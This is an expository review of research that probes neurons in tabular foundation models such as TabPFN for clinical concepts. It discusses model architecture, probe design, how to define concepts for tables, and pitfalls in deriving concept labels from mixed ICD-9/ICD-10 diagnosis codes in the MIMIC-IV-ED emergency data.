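# Probing neurons for high-level concepts in tabular foundation models

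## Tabular foundation models, neurons and probes

A tabular foundation model is a neural network that makes predictions from tables, such as a hospital register with one row per visit and one column per measurement. Its developers train it once on a very large number of tables, and users then apply it to their own tables without further training. Before these models, analysts normally trained a new model for each table, most often a collection of decision trees. The best-known tabular foundation model is TabPFN (Tabular Prior-data Fitted Network), which began at the University of Freiburg. The company Prior Labs now develops it.

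TabPFN makes predictions using several million learned weights, none of which is labelled with a meaning. Interpretability researchers look inside such networks for parts that match concepts people use. With a table of emergency patients, for example, they might test whether one of the numbers the network computes for each patient tracks whether that patient is in shock, meaning that their circulation is too weak to supply their organs. Researchers call such a number a neuron and a test for such a link a probe. What counts as a neuron or a probe depends a good deal on how the model works.

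### Training on invented tables

*Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, TabPFN v2, which was pretrained entirely on synthetic data. A program generates this data by first drawing a random causal graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows, where each node's value is computed from the values of the nodes pointing to it plus some noise. Random numbers enter at the top of the graph and travel down the arrows. Each arrow applies a randomly drawn operation, such as a small neural network, a decision tree or a rule that turns numbers into categories. One pass through the graph makes one row. The program then picks some nodes as columns and another as the target, the value to predict, and makes the data messier by warping scales, binning values and deleting cells.

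Every table comes from a new graph. The network was trained on about 130 million tables, over about two million steps of 64 tables each. The tables were small, with at most 2,048 training rows and 160 columns.

The exercise was always the same. The network receives a table in which some rows lack their target value and has to fill the gap. Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *TabICLv2*, a competing model trained in the same way, write the quantity to minimise as

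L(θ) = E [ −log q_θ(y_test | x_test, D_train) ]

Here D_train is the set of rows with known targets, x_test is a row without one, y_test is its true target, and q_θ is the probability that a network with weights θ assigns to a target value. The average E is over all the tables that the program can generate. A network that does well on this average approximates a Bayesian prediction. Roughly, it predicts as if it had considered every process the program might have drawn and given most weight to those that fit the rows in its input. The network therefore learns a general procedure for learning from a table during pretraining.

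To use the network, someone gives it labelled rows from a real table, called context rows, together with the rows to predict, and it returns its predictions in a single pass. Researchers call this in-context learning. Applying the model to one set of context rows is called a fit, even though no weights change.

### From a table to a neuron

TabPFN v2 first converts every column to numbers and rescales each column by its mean and spread over the context rows. A learned linear map then turns each cell, or in the default model each pair of cells from two columns, into a vector. Every row also has a separate position for the target, which holds a dummy label in the rows to be predicted (Gupta, Sethi and Kumar, 2026, *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*). The model adds a random vector to each column so that it can distinguish columns with the same statistics. It does not use column names, so the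 network receives a column called "Heart rate" only as rescaled numbers.

A stack of layers then processes these vectors. Each layer applies attention twice. Attention gives each position a weighted mixture of the vectors at other positions, with weights that the network computes for each input. Each cell first attends to the other cells in its row, then to the cells of the same column in other rows. The layer ends with a small feed-forward network. The rows to predict can attend to the context rows but not to each other, so one new patient cannot affect the prediction for another. After the last layer, the model computes its prediction from the vector at the target position.

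For a new patient with very low blood pressure and a fast pulse, attention along the row lets the target position draw on both measurements. Attention down the column lets the model compare this patient with earlier ones, some of whom went to intensive care. By the later layers, the vector at the target position can therefore combine information from the row and the column.

Hollmann and colleagues recommend using the last layer's vector at the target position as an embedding of the row. Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, the first study to look for concept neurons in TabPFN, took the vector at this position from all 12 layers of version 2.0.9. Each vector has 192 coordinates. They define a neuron as one coordinate in one layer, which gives 12 × 192 = 2,304 neurons. They also stopped TabPFN from running each table several times with the columns shuffled and averaging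 the answers, so each neuron has one activation per patient.

The 2,304 neurons cover only part of what the network holds about each patient. Their table had 64 columns. If the model takes these in pairs, each patient occupies about 33 positions, including the target, and so more than 6,000 numbers per layer. The embedding holds 192 of them and leaves out anything the network keeps only in, say, the blood-pressure cell. The neurons also overlap. Each layer adds its result to what it received, and *Is One Layer Enough?* (Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger, 2026), which compared layers in six tabular models, found that neighbouring layers generally hold very similar embeddings. Coordinate 49 in layer 8 may well be nearly the same as coordinate 49 in layer 9.

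A neuron's activation for a new patient also depends on the earlier patients in the context rows. Replacing them with other patients can change the activation, even though the model's weights stay the same.

### Which TabPFN?

The second neuron study, *ConceptTracer* (2026), reports a neuron in layer 22, so it cannot have used the 12-layer model. It appeared in April, before TabPFN-3, so its model was presumably TabPFN-2.5 or 2.6. Both keep the cell-by-cell design, and 2.5 has more layers. If the model has 24 layers of 192 coordinates each, a search would cover 4,608 neurons.

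TabPFN-3 changed the design to an architecture adapted from TabICLv2, according to Prior Labs' technical report *TabPFN-3* (May 2026). One stage processes each column, a second compresses each row into a single vector, and the in-context stage then works on these row vectors. *When Does Depth Help?* (Gong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports 24 in-context layers with 512 coordinates each, which makes 12,288 neurons if each coordinate in each layer counts as one.

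The newest version, Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), dates from 14 September and doubles the width to 1,024 coordinates. It ranks first on seven benchmarks in the company's own comparison. Its current rivals include TabICLv2 and Google's TabFM, which Kong and Das announced at the end of June in *Introducing TabFM* (2026).

Both neuron studies concern models that their developers have since replaced. The replacement matters more than an ordinary update because it changed the role of the embedding. In v2, the embedding belongs to the target cell, which is one of many positions in the row. In TabPFN-3, it is all that remains of the row once the in-context stage begins, so it must hold all the information about a patient. Single neurons might therefore carry more information or be easier to find, but the v2 results are not enough to tell which.

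### Where a disease could come from

Medicine also has health-record sequence models, which are a different kind of foundation model from tabular ones, though it is easy to expect the two to work alike. A health-record sequence model trains on patients' histories as time-ordered sequences of coded events, much as a language model trains on words. One of its tokens is R57, the International Classification of Diseases code for shock. This code appears repeatedly in the training data alongside the codes, drugs and procedures that tend to surround it, and training adjusts the model's weights accordingly. The weights can therefore store lasting information about shock before the model receives a new patient's data.

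Rezaei Balef and colleagues distinguish tabular models from language models by their training data. A language model trains on real text and can memorise the association between Paris and France, whereas tabular models typically train on synthetic tasks, and it is unclear what they memorise, if anything. TabPFN's synthetic training tables contain no patients or diseases, and TabPFN v2 never reads column names. Any clinical concept inside it therefore has to arise during the fit, from the columns and context rows it is given.

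Qu and colleagues point to two exceptions to this rule. TabDPT was trained on real tables, and Real-TabPFN is TabPFN v2 with further pretraining on real tables. For these models, we would have to check each table before claiming that the pretraining data included no diseases. The claim does hold for TabPFN v2, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2.

The search for a shock neuron in TabPFN could still succeed. Pretraining could plausibly have produced a neuron that responds when several columns take extreme values together, in a combination that was associated with the target in the context rows. Such a neuron might pick out patients in shock on an emergency table and borrowers about to default on a table of loans. The label "shock neuron" would then fairly describe its behaviour on the emergency table but not what it responds to in general.

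Sequence models have a different problem because their input may already contain the token R57, the ICD-10 code for shock. In that case, finding shock in the activations shows little more than that they still encode the input.

### Probes, and how a network might store a concept

A probe is a simple function that predicts some property of a row from the network's activations. Gupta and colleagues write it as φ: ℝ^d → 𝒴, a map from d activations to the property. In one of their experiments, TabPFN v2 had to predict z = a·b + c from the columns a, b and c. The table had no column for the product a·b, but a linear probe could recover it from the middle layers and, less well, from the later ones. Gupta and colleagues take this as evidence that the model computes the product as an intermediate step in predicting z.

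Researchers usually keep probes weak, because a powerful probe can compute the property itself from simpler information in the activations. They also have to choose carefully which rows to probe. Rezaei Balef and colleagues used only the rows awaiting prediction, since the embeddings of context rows contain the target from the start. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, stresses that a probe may score well merely because the input reveals the property, and that the model does not necessarily use what a probe can decode.

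The narrowest probe uses one neuron at a time. It can only succeed if a single neuron's activation reveals the concept, and there are good reasons to doubt that networks generally store concepts this way. Suppose a layer had two neurons and had to represent three concepts. It could give each concept its own direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). As long as only one concept is present at a time, anyone who knows the directions can identify it from the two activations. But the first neuron's activation changes for all three concepts, and the second's changes for two of them.

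The example shows both distributed representation, in which a concept is spread over several neurons, and superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons, so that some neurons must be shared. Knauer and Rodner explain that a network with fewer neurons than independent concepts cannot give every concept a direction at right angles to all the others. Their data include 5,684 diagnosis codes at the finest level, while a layer has 192 coordinates. The codes are far from independent, and TabPFN need not represent them all, so the comparison only shows how easily concepts could outnumber coordinates.

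The opposite extreme is the "grandmother cell", a neuroscience term for a neuron that responds to only one concept, such as the sight of one's grandmother. A network with many such neurons would be easy to interpret, but if superposition is the rule, researchers need more complex tools, such as sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that try to separate the concepts sharing a neuron into learned features. Knauer and Rodner argue for looking at single neurons anyway, mainly because these tools usually require training more models and a plain search might sometimes be enough.

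### What would make "this neuron represents shock" true?

Suppose a search finds a neuron in layer 8 whose activation is reliably higher for patients with the code R57 (shock) in their record. On the weakest definition of "represents", this neuron represents shock. However, the blood-pressure column with its sign reversed would also meet that definition, as would any neuron that copies it, and few people would say that the column represents shock. To count as representing shock, a neuron should at least provide information about shock that no single column provides.

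A shock neuron should also be specific to shock. The embedding comes from the stage where the model prepares its prediction, so if the target is transfer to intensive care, some neurons there are likely to become more active for any gravely ill patient. Such a neuron will be associated with shock, but also with sepsis, major bleeding and many other conditions. A better name for it would be "severity", or perhaps just "likely to need intensive care", which is what the model predicts.

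If setting the neuron to a low value for a patient in shock did not change the prediction, the neuron would record shock without the model using it. Whether to call that representation is partly a matter of taste, but it would not explain any prediction. In TabPFN, the neuron's activation also depends on the context rows. Evidence about a neuron usually comes from one fit on one table, so it may not hold when the same network is given a different table.

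The claim can also fail in a way that is only weak evidence against the model. For example, the network might represent shock across 40 neurons together, without any single neuron representing it.

All of these tests compare activations with a list of patients who were in shock, but R57 in a record means only that somebody entered that code. The list would also be different if it used R570 (cardiogenic shock) or all codes starting with R, which cover symptoms and signs of every kind.

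## Deciding what counts as a high-level concept

High-level concepts are harder to choose for tables than for images, where the choice is rarely difficult. "Striped" clearly describes more than a single pixel, and anyone can check it by looking at the picture. But a table's columns already have names that people understand. If a model received a heart-rate column, a neuron for "fast heart rate" may only copy that column.

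Explaining predictions column by column has its own problems, particularly when there are hundreds of columns. *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) notes that several recent works question explanations built from raw inputs. Researchers have not agreed on a replacement, and *What’s in the Bottle?*, a 2026 survey by Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, still treats the definition of concepts as an open challenge. For tables, researchers have at least six definitions to choose from, and these conflict even in ordinary cases.

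An invented emergency patient illustrates the disagreements. She is 71 and arrived by ambulance. Her heart rate is 124, her blood pressure is 82 over 48, she takes 26 breaths a minute, her temperature is 38.6 °C and her oxygen saturation is 93%. Her row has eight columns, counting the two blood-pressure readings separately. The target is whether she goes to intensive care within 12 hours. Hospital staff later enter the code R57 (shock) in her record, and she dies in the hospital on the fourth day, but neither fact is in the row. The candidate concepts are "age over 65", "shock" and "died in hospital".

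### Concepts computed from the columns

Under the simplest definition, a concept is a true-or-false condition on columns. "Age over 65" qualifies. "Shock" qualifies if someone writes a rule for it, say a systolic pressure (the higher reading) below 90 and a heart rate above 100, which this patient meets. "Died in hospital" does not qualify, because no column records it. Labels defined this way take almost no effort to produce, and anyone can recompute them. But a rule can easily miss cases of the concept it is named after. Some heart drugs slow the pulse, so a patient taking them could be in shock and still not meet the rule.

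Established medical scores have the same problem. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) takes its clinical concepts from the SOFA score, which grades the failure of six organ systems from 0 to 4. Scores of 0 and 1 become "normal", 2 and 3 "moderate" and 4 "severe", which gives three concepts per organ system and 18 in total. Under the original SOFA rules, low blood pressure scores only 1 until doctors give drugs to raise it, so the invented patient's circulation would count as normal on arrival. The 18 concepts are also not independent, since exactly one of the three is true for each organ system.

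Zarlenga, Shams and colleagues (2023), in *TabCBM*, claim the first definition of a high-level concept for tabular data. As *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) words it, a concept is a nonlinear function of a subset of correlated columns. In symbols, that is

c = g(x_S)

where S is a set of correlated columns, x_S holds the row's values in those columns, and g is a nonlinear function. Heart rate divided by systolic pressure is an example, which emergency doctors know as the shock index. For this patient it is 124/82, or about 1.5, roughly twice the upper end of the normal range.

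"Shock" fits this definition well. "Age over 65" does not, because it involves only one column, although the threshold is nonlinear. Death in hospital is not a function of the columns, since two patients with the same readings can have different outcomes. The risk of death could be such a function.

There is good reason to require correlated columns, because columns that move together may have a common cause, and people often have a word for that cause. For example, blood pressure tends to fall as the pulse rises when circulation fails. But the requirement also allows near-duplicates, such as the two strongly correlated blood-pressure readings, where a function of both may tell a doctor little more than either one. It can also exclude useful combinations, such as whether a heart rate is fast for someone's age, in a table of adults where heart rate and age are hardly correlated.

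A concept bottleneck model first predicts the values of some concepts and then predicts the target from those values. Experts usually have to label the concepts in the training data, but TabCBM (Tabular Concept Bottleneck Model) can learn with labels for only some of its concepts, or with none. Without labels, it learns only from the columns and the target, so its concepts will largely be combinations of columns that help predict the target.

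Zarlenga and colleagues report that TabCBM matched or beat the best existing methods on synthetic and real tables. It discovered important concepts in synthetic datasets inspired by tasks such as single-cell RNA sequencing, which measures gene activity in individual cells. An expert could also improve the model's performance by correcting a mispredicted concept. The synthetic results are encouraging, but whoever builds a synthetic table knows which concepts went into it. With a hospital table, someone would have to compare a discovered function with patients' records before calling it "shock" rather than, say, "gravely ill".

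### Concepts as groups of columns

CAT, short for Concept-bAsed Taylor additive model, asks less of experts than a labelled bottleneck does. Duong, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *CAT*, have someone who knows the table sort its columns into groups, and each group counts as a concept. They sorted the 126 columns of a table of Airbnb listings into amenities (100 columns), host (7), reviews (7), location (5), property (4) and listing conditions (3). A small neural network turns each group into a single number,

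z_m = g_m(X_m)

where X_m holds the columns in group m and g_m is that group's network. A polynomial in the six numbers then predicts the price. If it goes up to second order, it has 6 single terms, 6 squares and 15 products of pairs, which makes 27 terms. The same polynomial on the 126 separate columns would have 8,127.

The grouping reduces accuracy only slightly. On the Airbnb prices, the second-order version of CAT had an error of 0.549, against 0.513 for XGBoost, a large collection of decision trees that is hard to interpret. A rival method that fits a second-order polynomial to the separate columns reached 0.566. When Duong and colleagues removed the networks that summarise the groups, CAT's error rose to 0.598 and its parameters increased from about 49,000 to 131,000. They did not compare CAT with other concept-based models, saying that these need experts to label the concepts, although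 TabCBM, published a year earlier, does not.

It is less clear what the six numbers mean. Location and property contributed most to the predicted price, which Duong and colleagues take as a sign that the model reasons much as people do. But the location number runs from about −0.8 to −0.2 and has no unit. Training adjusted it to predict price, so it is probably closer to "expensive area" than to "location". *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) lists this sort of leakage as a weakness of concept-based models. Leakage means that a concept's value carries more information about the target than its name suggests. Another of CAT's experiments, on predicting whether offenders will reoffend, merges age, sex and race into a single "demographic" number, but anyone checking that model for racial bias would want those columns kept separate.

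For the emergency patient, CAT would put age under "demographics" and most of the other columns under "vital signs", and the vital-signs network might return −0.4. CAT would count "vital signs" as a concept, but none of the three candidates. "Vital signs" is a topic, so it cannot be true or false of a patient. CAT's advantages are that a user can sort the columns from a description of them, without labelling any rows, and that 27 terms fit on a page.

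### Concepts that people bring to the table

A doctor can also define a concept by picking out example patients instead of writing a formula. The concept is then whatever distinguishes those patients' rows from the others. All three candidates can be defined this way if someone can find enough examples. This method suits conditions that doctors recognise more easily than they can define. However, the examples may have more than one thing in common. If thirty patients in shock are also mostly old and mostly came by ambulance, we can't tell from the examples alone whether the concept is shock, old age or arrival by ambulance.

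Another option is to take the label from an outside record, such as a diagnosis code, as Knauer and Rodner did in their search of TabPFN. A patient is labelled with "shock" if her record contains the code R57. Under this definition, "over 65" is not a concept because there is no diagnosis code for it. Death in hospital is recorded in the discharge record, so it counts only if the definition includes records other than diagnoses.

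*ConceptDistil* (2022) comes from fraud detection, where analysts review suspicious transactions. Its concepts are terms from a taxonomy these analysts already use, such as "suspicious payment" (an invented example). It trains a separate network to imitate an existing model and explain that model's predictions in these terms. Earlier methods trained the model itself to produce the explanations. According to *ConceptDistil*, this made the main predictions worse and only worked for neural networks, while many people who work with tables still prefer gradient-boosted trees such as XGBoost.

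An emergency department's taxonomy would certainly include "shock" and might include "elderly patient". "Died in hospital" would be a strange entry, because it is an outcome staff try to prevent, not a reason to send someone to intensive care. The main advantage of a taxonomy is that its users already understand the terms, but some terms may depend on information the table does not record.

*ConceptDistil* used concepts on tables a year before TabCBM, so TabCBM can claim to be first only in giving a general definition of tabular concepts. But *Incorporating Expert Rules into Neural Networks in the Framework of Concept-Based Learning* (2024) credits a different work with an idea of how to define concepts over tabular data.

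| Definition | Age over 65 | Shock | Died in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on columns | Yes | Only through a rule that approximates it | No |
| Nonlinear function of correlated columns | No | Yes | No, only the risk of it |
| Group of columns | No | No | No |
| Example rows | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Diagnosis code | No | Yes | No |
| Term from a users' taxonomy | If staff use the term | Yes | Probably not |

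### Can the row settle whether a patient has the concept?

Definitions differ most in whether the concept is computed from the columns or taken from another source. Suppose ten patients have the same eight column values and six of them later receive the code R57. A concept computed from the columns applies to all ten patients or to none, whereas a concept defined by the code applies only to those six.

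This limits what any neuron can achieve. Within one fit of TabPFN, identical rows awaiting prediction produce identical activations, so every neuron has the same value for all ten patients. The best a probe can do is assign all ten to shock and be right about six. In general, the highest possible accuracy is

A = E[ max(p(x), 1 − p(x)) ]

where p(x) is the share of patients with row x who have the concept, and E is the average over patients. For a condition on columns, p(x) is always 0 or 1, so perfect accuracy is possible. For a diagnosis code it usually is not. If a neuron scores lower on R57 than on a blood-pressure rule, the reason may simply be that the row leaves out something the doctors knew.

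One argument for computing concepts from columns is that it is unfair to expect a network to represent information missing from its input. A rule also specifies exactly what the neuron is supposed to track. The opposing argument is that nobody needs to search a network for a rule they could have typed in one line. A shock neuron would be interesting because the network had put together something close to a diagnosis without being given the formula.

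The second argument seems stronger for a search of TabPFN's neurons, but the rule is still useful as a comparison. If a neuron predicts R57 no better than "low pressure and fast pulse" does, there is little reason to think the network represents more than that simple combination.

Researchers also disagree about whether to choose the concepts before looking inside the network. Sinha and Zhang divide concept-based models by whether people supply the concept labels. Choosing first keeps the vocabulary familiar, but the network may rely on a combination of columns that has no name in medicine, and a search based on a list of diagnoses would miss it. Duong and colleagues point out that concept bottleneck models can similarly lose accuracy when the labelled concepts leave out information needed for the prediction. The alternative, used in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Tabular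 Data*, is to name features after a network has learned them. This finds what the network has learned, but the names are guesses that someone has to check.

### Tests for a candidate concept

TabCBM and CAT build their concepts into a new network. A researcher probing TabPFN works with an already trained network and has to supply both the concept and its labels. Some concepts that are suitable for building a model are of little use for probing.

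A candidate concept should depend on more than one column. "Age over 65" fails this test however well a probe predicts it, because the age column alone determines the label. Other concepts are only partly determined by one column. Systolic pressure alone probably predicts shock fairly well, so a researcher should measure how much better the full row predicts it than the best single column does. A concept that restates one column can still help check the method, because a probe that cannot detect "age over 65" in a model given the patient's age is probably faulty.

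The concept should not be the prediction target either, since finding "needs intensive care" in the embedding would only confirm that the model has learned to predict it. "Died in hospital" is not the target in this example, but patients who die have often been in intensive care, so a "severity" neuron would match both labels. Whether a label can count as a concept also depends on the fit, because TabPFN's users choose the target. If they use the same model to predict deaths, "died in hospital" becomes the target and transfer to intensive care becomes a possible concept.

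Someone must also be able to label the concept without using the model. The concepts that TabCBM discovers by itself fail this test as they stand, and so do CAT's numbers, because the model supplies both the concept and its values, which leaves nothing to compare them with. A rule on blood pressure passes because anyone can compute it without the model, but its labels still come from the same columns that the model received. The diagnosis code R57 is more independent of those columns, although the doctors who made the diagnosis had presumably seen the same low blood pressure.

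A concept must apply to enough patients, or the search will find too many chance matches. Suppose only two patients in a table have a certain diagnosis. A neuron unrelated to the diagnosis still has a probability of 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 of ranking both among the 5% of patients with the highest activations. Across the 2,304 neurons of the 12-layer TabPFN, about six would do so by chance. Testing thousands of rare diagnoses would turn up such neurons repeatedly. Very common concepts are also a problem because they leave few patients without the concept for comparison.

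Finally, the concept has to mean something to the people who will use the result. An intermediate product of two columns, like the one Gupta and colleagues recovered from TabPFN, may matter to a developer but not to a doctor. *Incorporating Expert Rules into Neural Networks in the Framework of Concept-Based Learning* cites the criticism that many models define concepts that are not interpretable in themselves. Giving a concept a familiar name does not fully solve this problem. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024), a study of images, warns that concept predictions can mislead people who assume that the model uses the inputs they would expect. A doctor would expect a "shock neuron" to depend on blood pressure and pulse. If it mostly followed arrival by ambulance, the name would mislead the doctor even if the neuron scored well.

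"Shock" passes all these tests if enough patients have it. But the last two tests can conflict. A cardiologist would learn more from a neuron for cardiogenic shock, in which the heart fails to pump enough blood, than from one for shock in general. Fewer patients have cardiogenic shock, though, so the evidence would be weaker.

### Two meanings of "high-level"

Diagnosis codes seem to offer an easy solution to this problem, because a researcher can move up the hierarchy to include more patients. For example, cardiogenic shock has the full code R570, which belongs to the category R57, which in turn belongs to the letter R. The neuron studies call these levels low, mid and high, which can cause confusion because "high-level concept" usually means something more abstract than a column.

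Moving up the code hierarchy makes a concept broader, but not necessarily more abstract. A patient has the top-level concept R if any of her codes starts with R, so the label covers hundreds of different findings, including coughs, headaches and shock. A concept is more abstract the further it is from any single column, and codes at the same level can differ in this. For example, R031 and R570 are both full codes at the bottom of the hierarchy. R031 means "nonspecific low blood-pressure reading", which nearly restates a column. R570, cardiogenic shock, is much more abstract because it concerns the cause of the patient's condition, which no column in her row records.

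A neuron that matches the letter R therefore does not necessarily capture a more abstract idea than one that matches R570. It may be easier to detect because many more patients have a code starting with R.

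## Turning diagnosis codes into concept labels

Both searches for concept neurons in TabPFN took their patients from a public database of visits to an emergency department in Boston. The database holds about 425,000 visits between 2011 and 2019, according to its official description, *MIMIC-IV-ED* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023). After each visit, trained coders enter up to nine diagnosis codes, which the hospital uses for billing. Researchers have to turn these codes into yes-or-no labels before comparing them with a neuron's activations.

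The codes belong to the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). In ICD-10-CM, the American edition of its tenth revision, a code starts with a letter and usually becomes more specific with each further character. Later characters can record details such as the side of the body, so a fracture of the left thigh bone at its first treatment (S72142A) has a different code from the same fracture on the right. Some codes have only three characters, such as I10 for high blood pressure.

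### Three patients, eleven concepts

Suppose the coder gives the invented 71-year-old woman in shock the codes R579 (shock, unspecified) and I10. A 58-year-old man in shock after a heart attack gets I214 (a type of heart attack) and R570 (cardiogenic shock). A 34-year-old man with unexplained chest pain gets only R079.

| Level | Concept | Woman, 71 | Man, 58 | Man, 34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | R: symptoms and signs | 1 | 1 | 1 |
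| Letter | I: circulatory diseases | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Category | R57: shock | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Category | R07: throat and chest pain | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Category | I10: high blood pressure | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Category | I21: heart attack | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Full code | R570: cardiogenic shock | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Full code | R579: shock, unspecified | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Full code | R079: chest pain, unspecified | 0 | 0 | 1 |
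| Full code | I10: high blood pressure | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Full code | I214: a type of heart attack | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Knauer and Rodner write these labels as a matrix B ∈ {0,1}^(M×C), with one row for each of the M patients and one column for each of the C concepts. An entry is 1 if any of the patient's codes begins with the concept's characters. I10 has two identical sets of labels because the code has no subdivisions.

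A label for a category is the logical "or" of the labels below it. For patient i,

b(i, R57) = max[ b(i, R570), b(i, R571), b(i, R578), b(i, R579) ]

so one cardiogenic shock is enough to make R57 true, and R57 is enough to make R true. A patient without R has a 0 for every code under R. Labels at different levels therefore depend on each other, and a neuron that tracks a common code will tend to match its category and its letter as well. In *ConceptTracer*, for example, both F32 (depressive episode) and F (all mental and behavioural disorders) are among the best-scoring concepts in three of the four prediction tasks. Everyone with F32 also has F, so this may well be one finding that appears twice.

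### Letters and chapters

Grouping codes by first letter gives different categories from the ICD chapters, the official top level of the classification. Some letters match a chapter, such as I for circulatory diseases, but ICD-10-CM used 25 letters for only 21 chapters in the years of the Boston data. V, W, X and Y share the chapter on external causes of injury and illness, where V covers transport accidents and W includes falls. D is split between two chapters, with tumours up to D49 and diseases of the blood from D50. H is split between the eye and ear chapters. In PhysioNet's *MIMIC-IV-ED Demo 2.2*, a small public sample of the data, a corneal ulcer and a case of tinnitus both have codes that start with H.

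If codes are labelled by their first letter, a neuron that responded to any accident would match four letters moderately well but none fully. A neuron for blood diseases would score too low on D, because D also includes tumours. Researchers can avoid both problems by looking up each code's official chapter instead of using its first letter.

### Which V?

A more serious problem is that the database contains codes from two versions of ICD. American hospitals switched from ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM in October 2015, in the middle of the period. According to *The diagnosis table*, a page of MIMIC's documentation, a code's meaning depends on the version number stored beside it. Most ICD-9 codes contain only digits, but two groups start with letters that have different meanings in ICD-10.

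| First characters | In ICD-9-CM | In ICD-10-CM |
|---|---|---|
| V | Supplementary health factors | Transport accidents |
| V58 | Aftercare, including long-term insulin use | People hurt in a pick-up truck or van without a collision |
| E | External causes of injury | Endocrine, nutritional and metabolic diseases |
| E87 | Medical accidents and reactions to procedures | Fluid, electrolyte and acid-base disorders |

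The PhysioNet sample contains more than a dozen V codes, all from ICD-9. They stand for things like insulin treatment, blood thinners, a pacemaker or an HIV infection without symptoms, and none relates to transport. ICD-9 puts traffic accidents under E, along with an "unspecified fall".

V is the concept in the best-scoring neuron–concept pair for three of Knauer and Rodner's four prediction tasks. They interpret V as transport accidents and suggest that one of these neurons may respond to signs of a chest injury from such an accident. This interpretation is reliable only if they kept the two code versions separate. Neither their paper nor *ConceptTracer* describes filtering codes by version or converting them.

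Both studies have 24 letter-level concepts, which partly shows how they handled the two ICD versions. If the researchers had taken the first character of every code in both versions, they should have found up to 35 concepts, because ICD-9 codes can start with any of ten digits. They must have removed or converted the numeric codes. If they kept only ICD-10 codes or converted the ICD-9 codes to ICD-10, V would mean transport accidents. If they instead kept every code that starts with a letter, whatever its version, V would mix people on blood thinners with people who were in car crashes.

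Among patients labelled V, Knauer and Rodner found that the columns most closely related to these neurons include recent emergency visits, dementia and cardiac arrhythmia. Many people with an arrhythmia take blood thinners or have a pacemaker, so these columns seem to fit the ICD-9 meaning of V at least as well as they fit accidents. This is weak evidence, since some people in accidents also have arrhythmias. Anyone with access to the database could settle the question in a few minutes by counting the ICD version numbers among the patients labelled V.

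The same check would help *ConceptTracer*, where one of the reported neurons matches E87, which the paper takes to mean fluid and electrolyte disorders. If ICD versions were mixed, the label would also include patients with an ICD-9 code such as E8799, for an abnormal reaction to a procedure.

### Filtering or converting

Keeping only ICD-10 codes is the simpler remedy, but it can discard much of the data. *Mimic-IV-ICD* (2023), a benchmark for automatic coding, has 209,359 hospital notes with ICD-9 codes and 122,317 with ICD-10 codes, so this filter would remove 63% of them. The notes come from MIMIC-IV, the larger hospital database to which the emergency data belong. The emergency data start three years later, so they should lose a smaller share.

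The alternative is to convert the older codes to ICD-10. MIMIC's *The d_icd_diagnoses table* mentions published conversion tables and notes that ICD-10 codes are generally more detailed. Other MIMIC users already do this. For example, PhysioNet's *MIMIC-IV-ECG-Ext-ICD* provides discharge diagnoses for heart recordings as ICD-10-CM codes.

Even after conversion, ICD-9 and ICD-10-CM group diseases differently. ICD-9 puts septic shock (78552), which results from an infection, in category 785 with unspecified shock (78550) and a fast heart rate. ICD-10-CM moves septic shock to R6521, outside category R57, "shock". The woman of 71 has a temperature of 38.6 °C, so a coder may well have recorded septic shock, in which case her label for R57 would be 0. A researcher who wants all patients in shock has to collect the codes by hand, because no single category contains them all.

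### A minimum of 100 cases

Knauer and Rodner scored neurons against 5,684 full codes, 1,239 categories and 24 letters. Many full codes and categories apply to only a few patients, or even one, so *ConceptTracer* dropped every concept with fewer than 100 cases, leaving 354 full codes, 282 categories and all 24 letters.

The filtered vocabulary has 94% fewer full codes and 77% fewer categories than the earlier one. *ConceptTracer* also removed training patients who appeared in the test set, which may account for some of the drop, but most of it surely comes from the filter. Having fewer concepts also tends to raise selectivity, the share of a neuron's association that goes to one concept, because the association is split among fewer concepts.

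The filter also makes the two lower levels more alike, reducing the number of full codes per category from 4.6 to about 1.3. A category such as "chest pain" may keep only one common code. The two labels then cover nearly the same patients, so a match at both levels is little more evidence than a match at one.

*ConceptTracer* does not specify where the researchers counted the 100 cases for each code, and whether 100 is enough depends on this. They cannot have counted them in the training sets for three of the tasks, which have only 352, 1,318 and 1,498 patients because the researchers removed most of the patients without the outcome to balance the two groups. For 354 codes to have 100 cases each, the patients' lists must contain at least 35,400 entries. Even with the maximum of nine codes per visit, 1,498 patients could supply only 13,482.

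The 35,400 entries almost certainly come from a larger set than the 7,512 patients used to train the hospitalisation predictor, either the full training data or the test set of 88,287 visits. The diagnosis table has 899,050 rows for about 425,000 visits, or roughly two codes per visit, so 7,512 patients would have about 16,000 entries. They would need nearly five codes each to reach 35,400.

The researchers seem more likely to have counted cases in the test set, since that would explain why all four tasks have the same number of concepts and would supply new patients for scoring. In that case, a concept at the 100-case threshold applies to about one visit in 880. If they counted in the original training set of 353,150 visits, a code with 100 cases there would have only about 25 in the test set, and a match based on so few would deserve much more suspicion.

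### Errors in the labels

A label can be wrong even when the version is right and the concept is common. Coders choose the codes after the patient has left the emergency department, so they can draw on tests done after arrival. They also code only the emergency department visit. If doctors first recognise a patient's shock on the ward the next morning, it goes into the list of hospital diagnoses, which Johnson and colleagues keep separate from the emergency table.

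Missing codes are probably the larger problem. Visits average about two codes each, so a 0 often means only that the coder had no reason to record the condition. One patient in PhysioNet's sample has 23 visits with codes, all in ICD-10. Only six of these include a code for diabetes, although some of the others may date from before the diagnosis. Four of the six are coded as type 2 diabetes and two as type 1, a different disease with a different cause, so at least some of these codes must be wrong.

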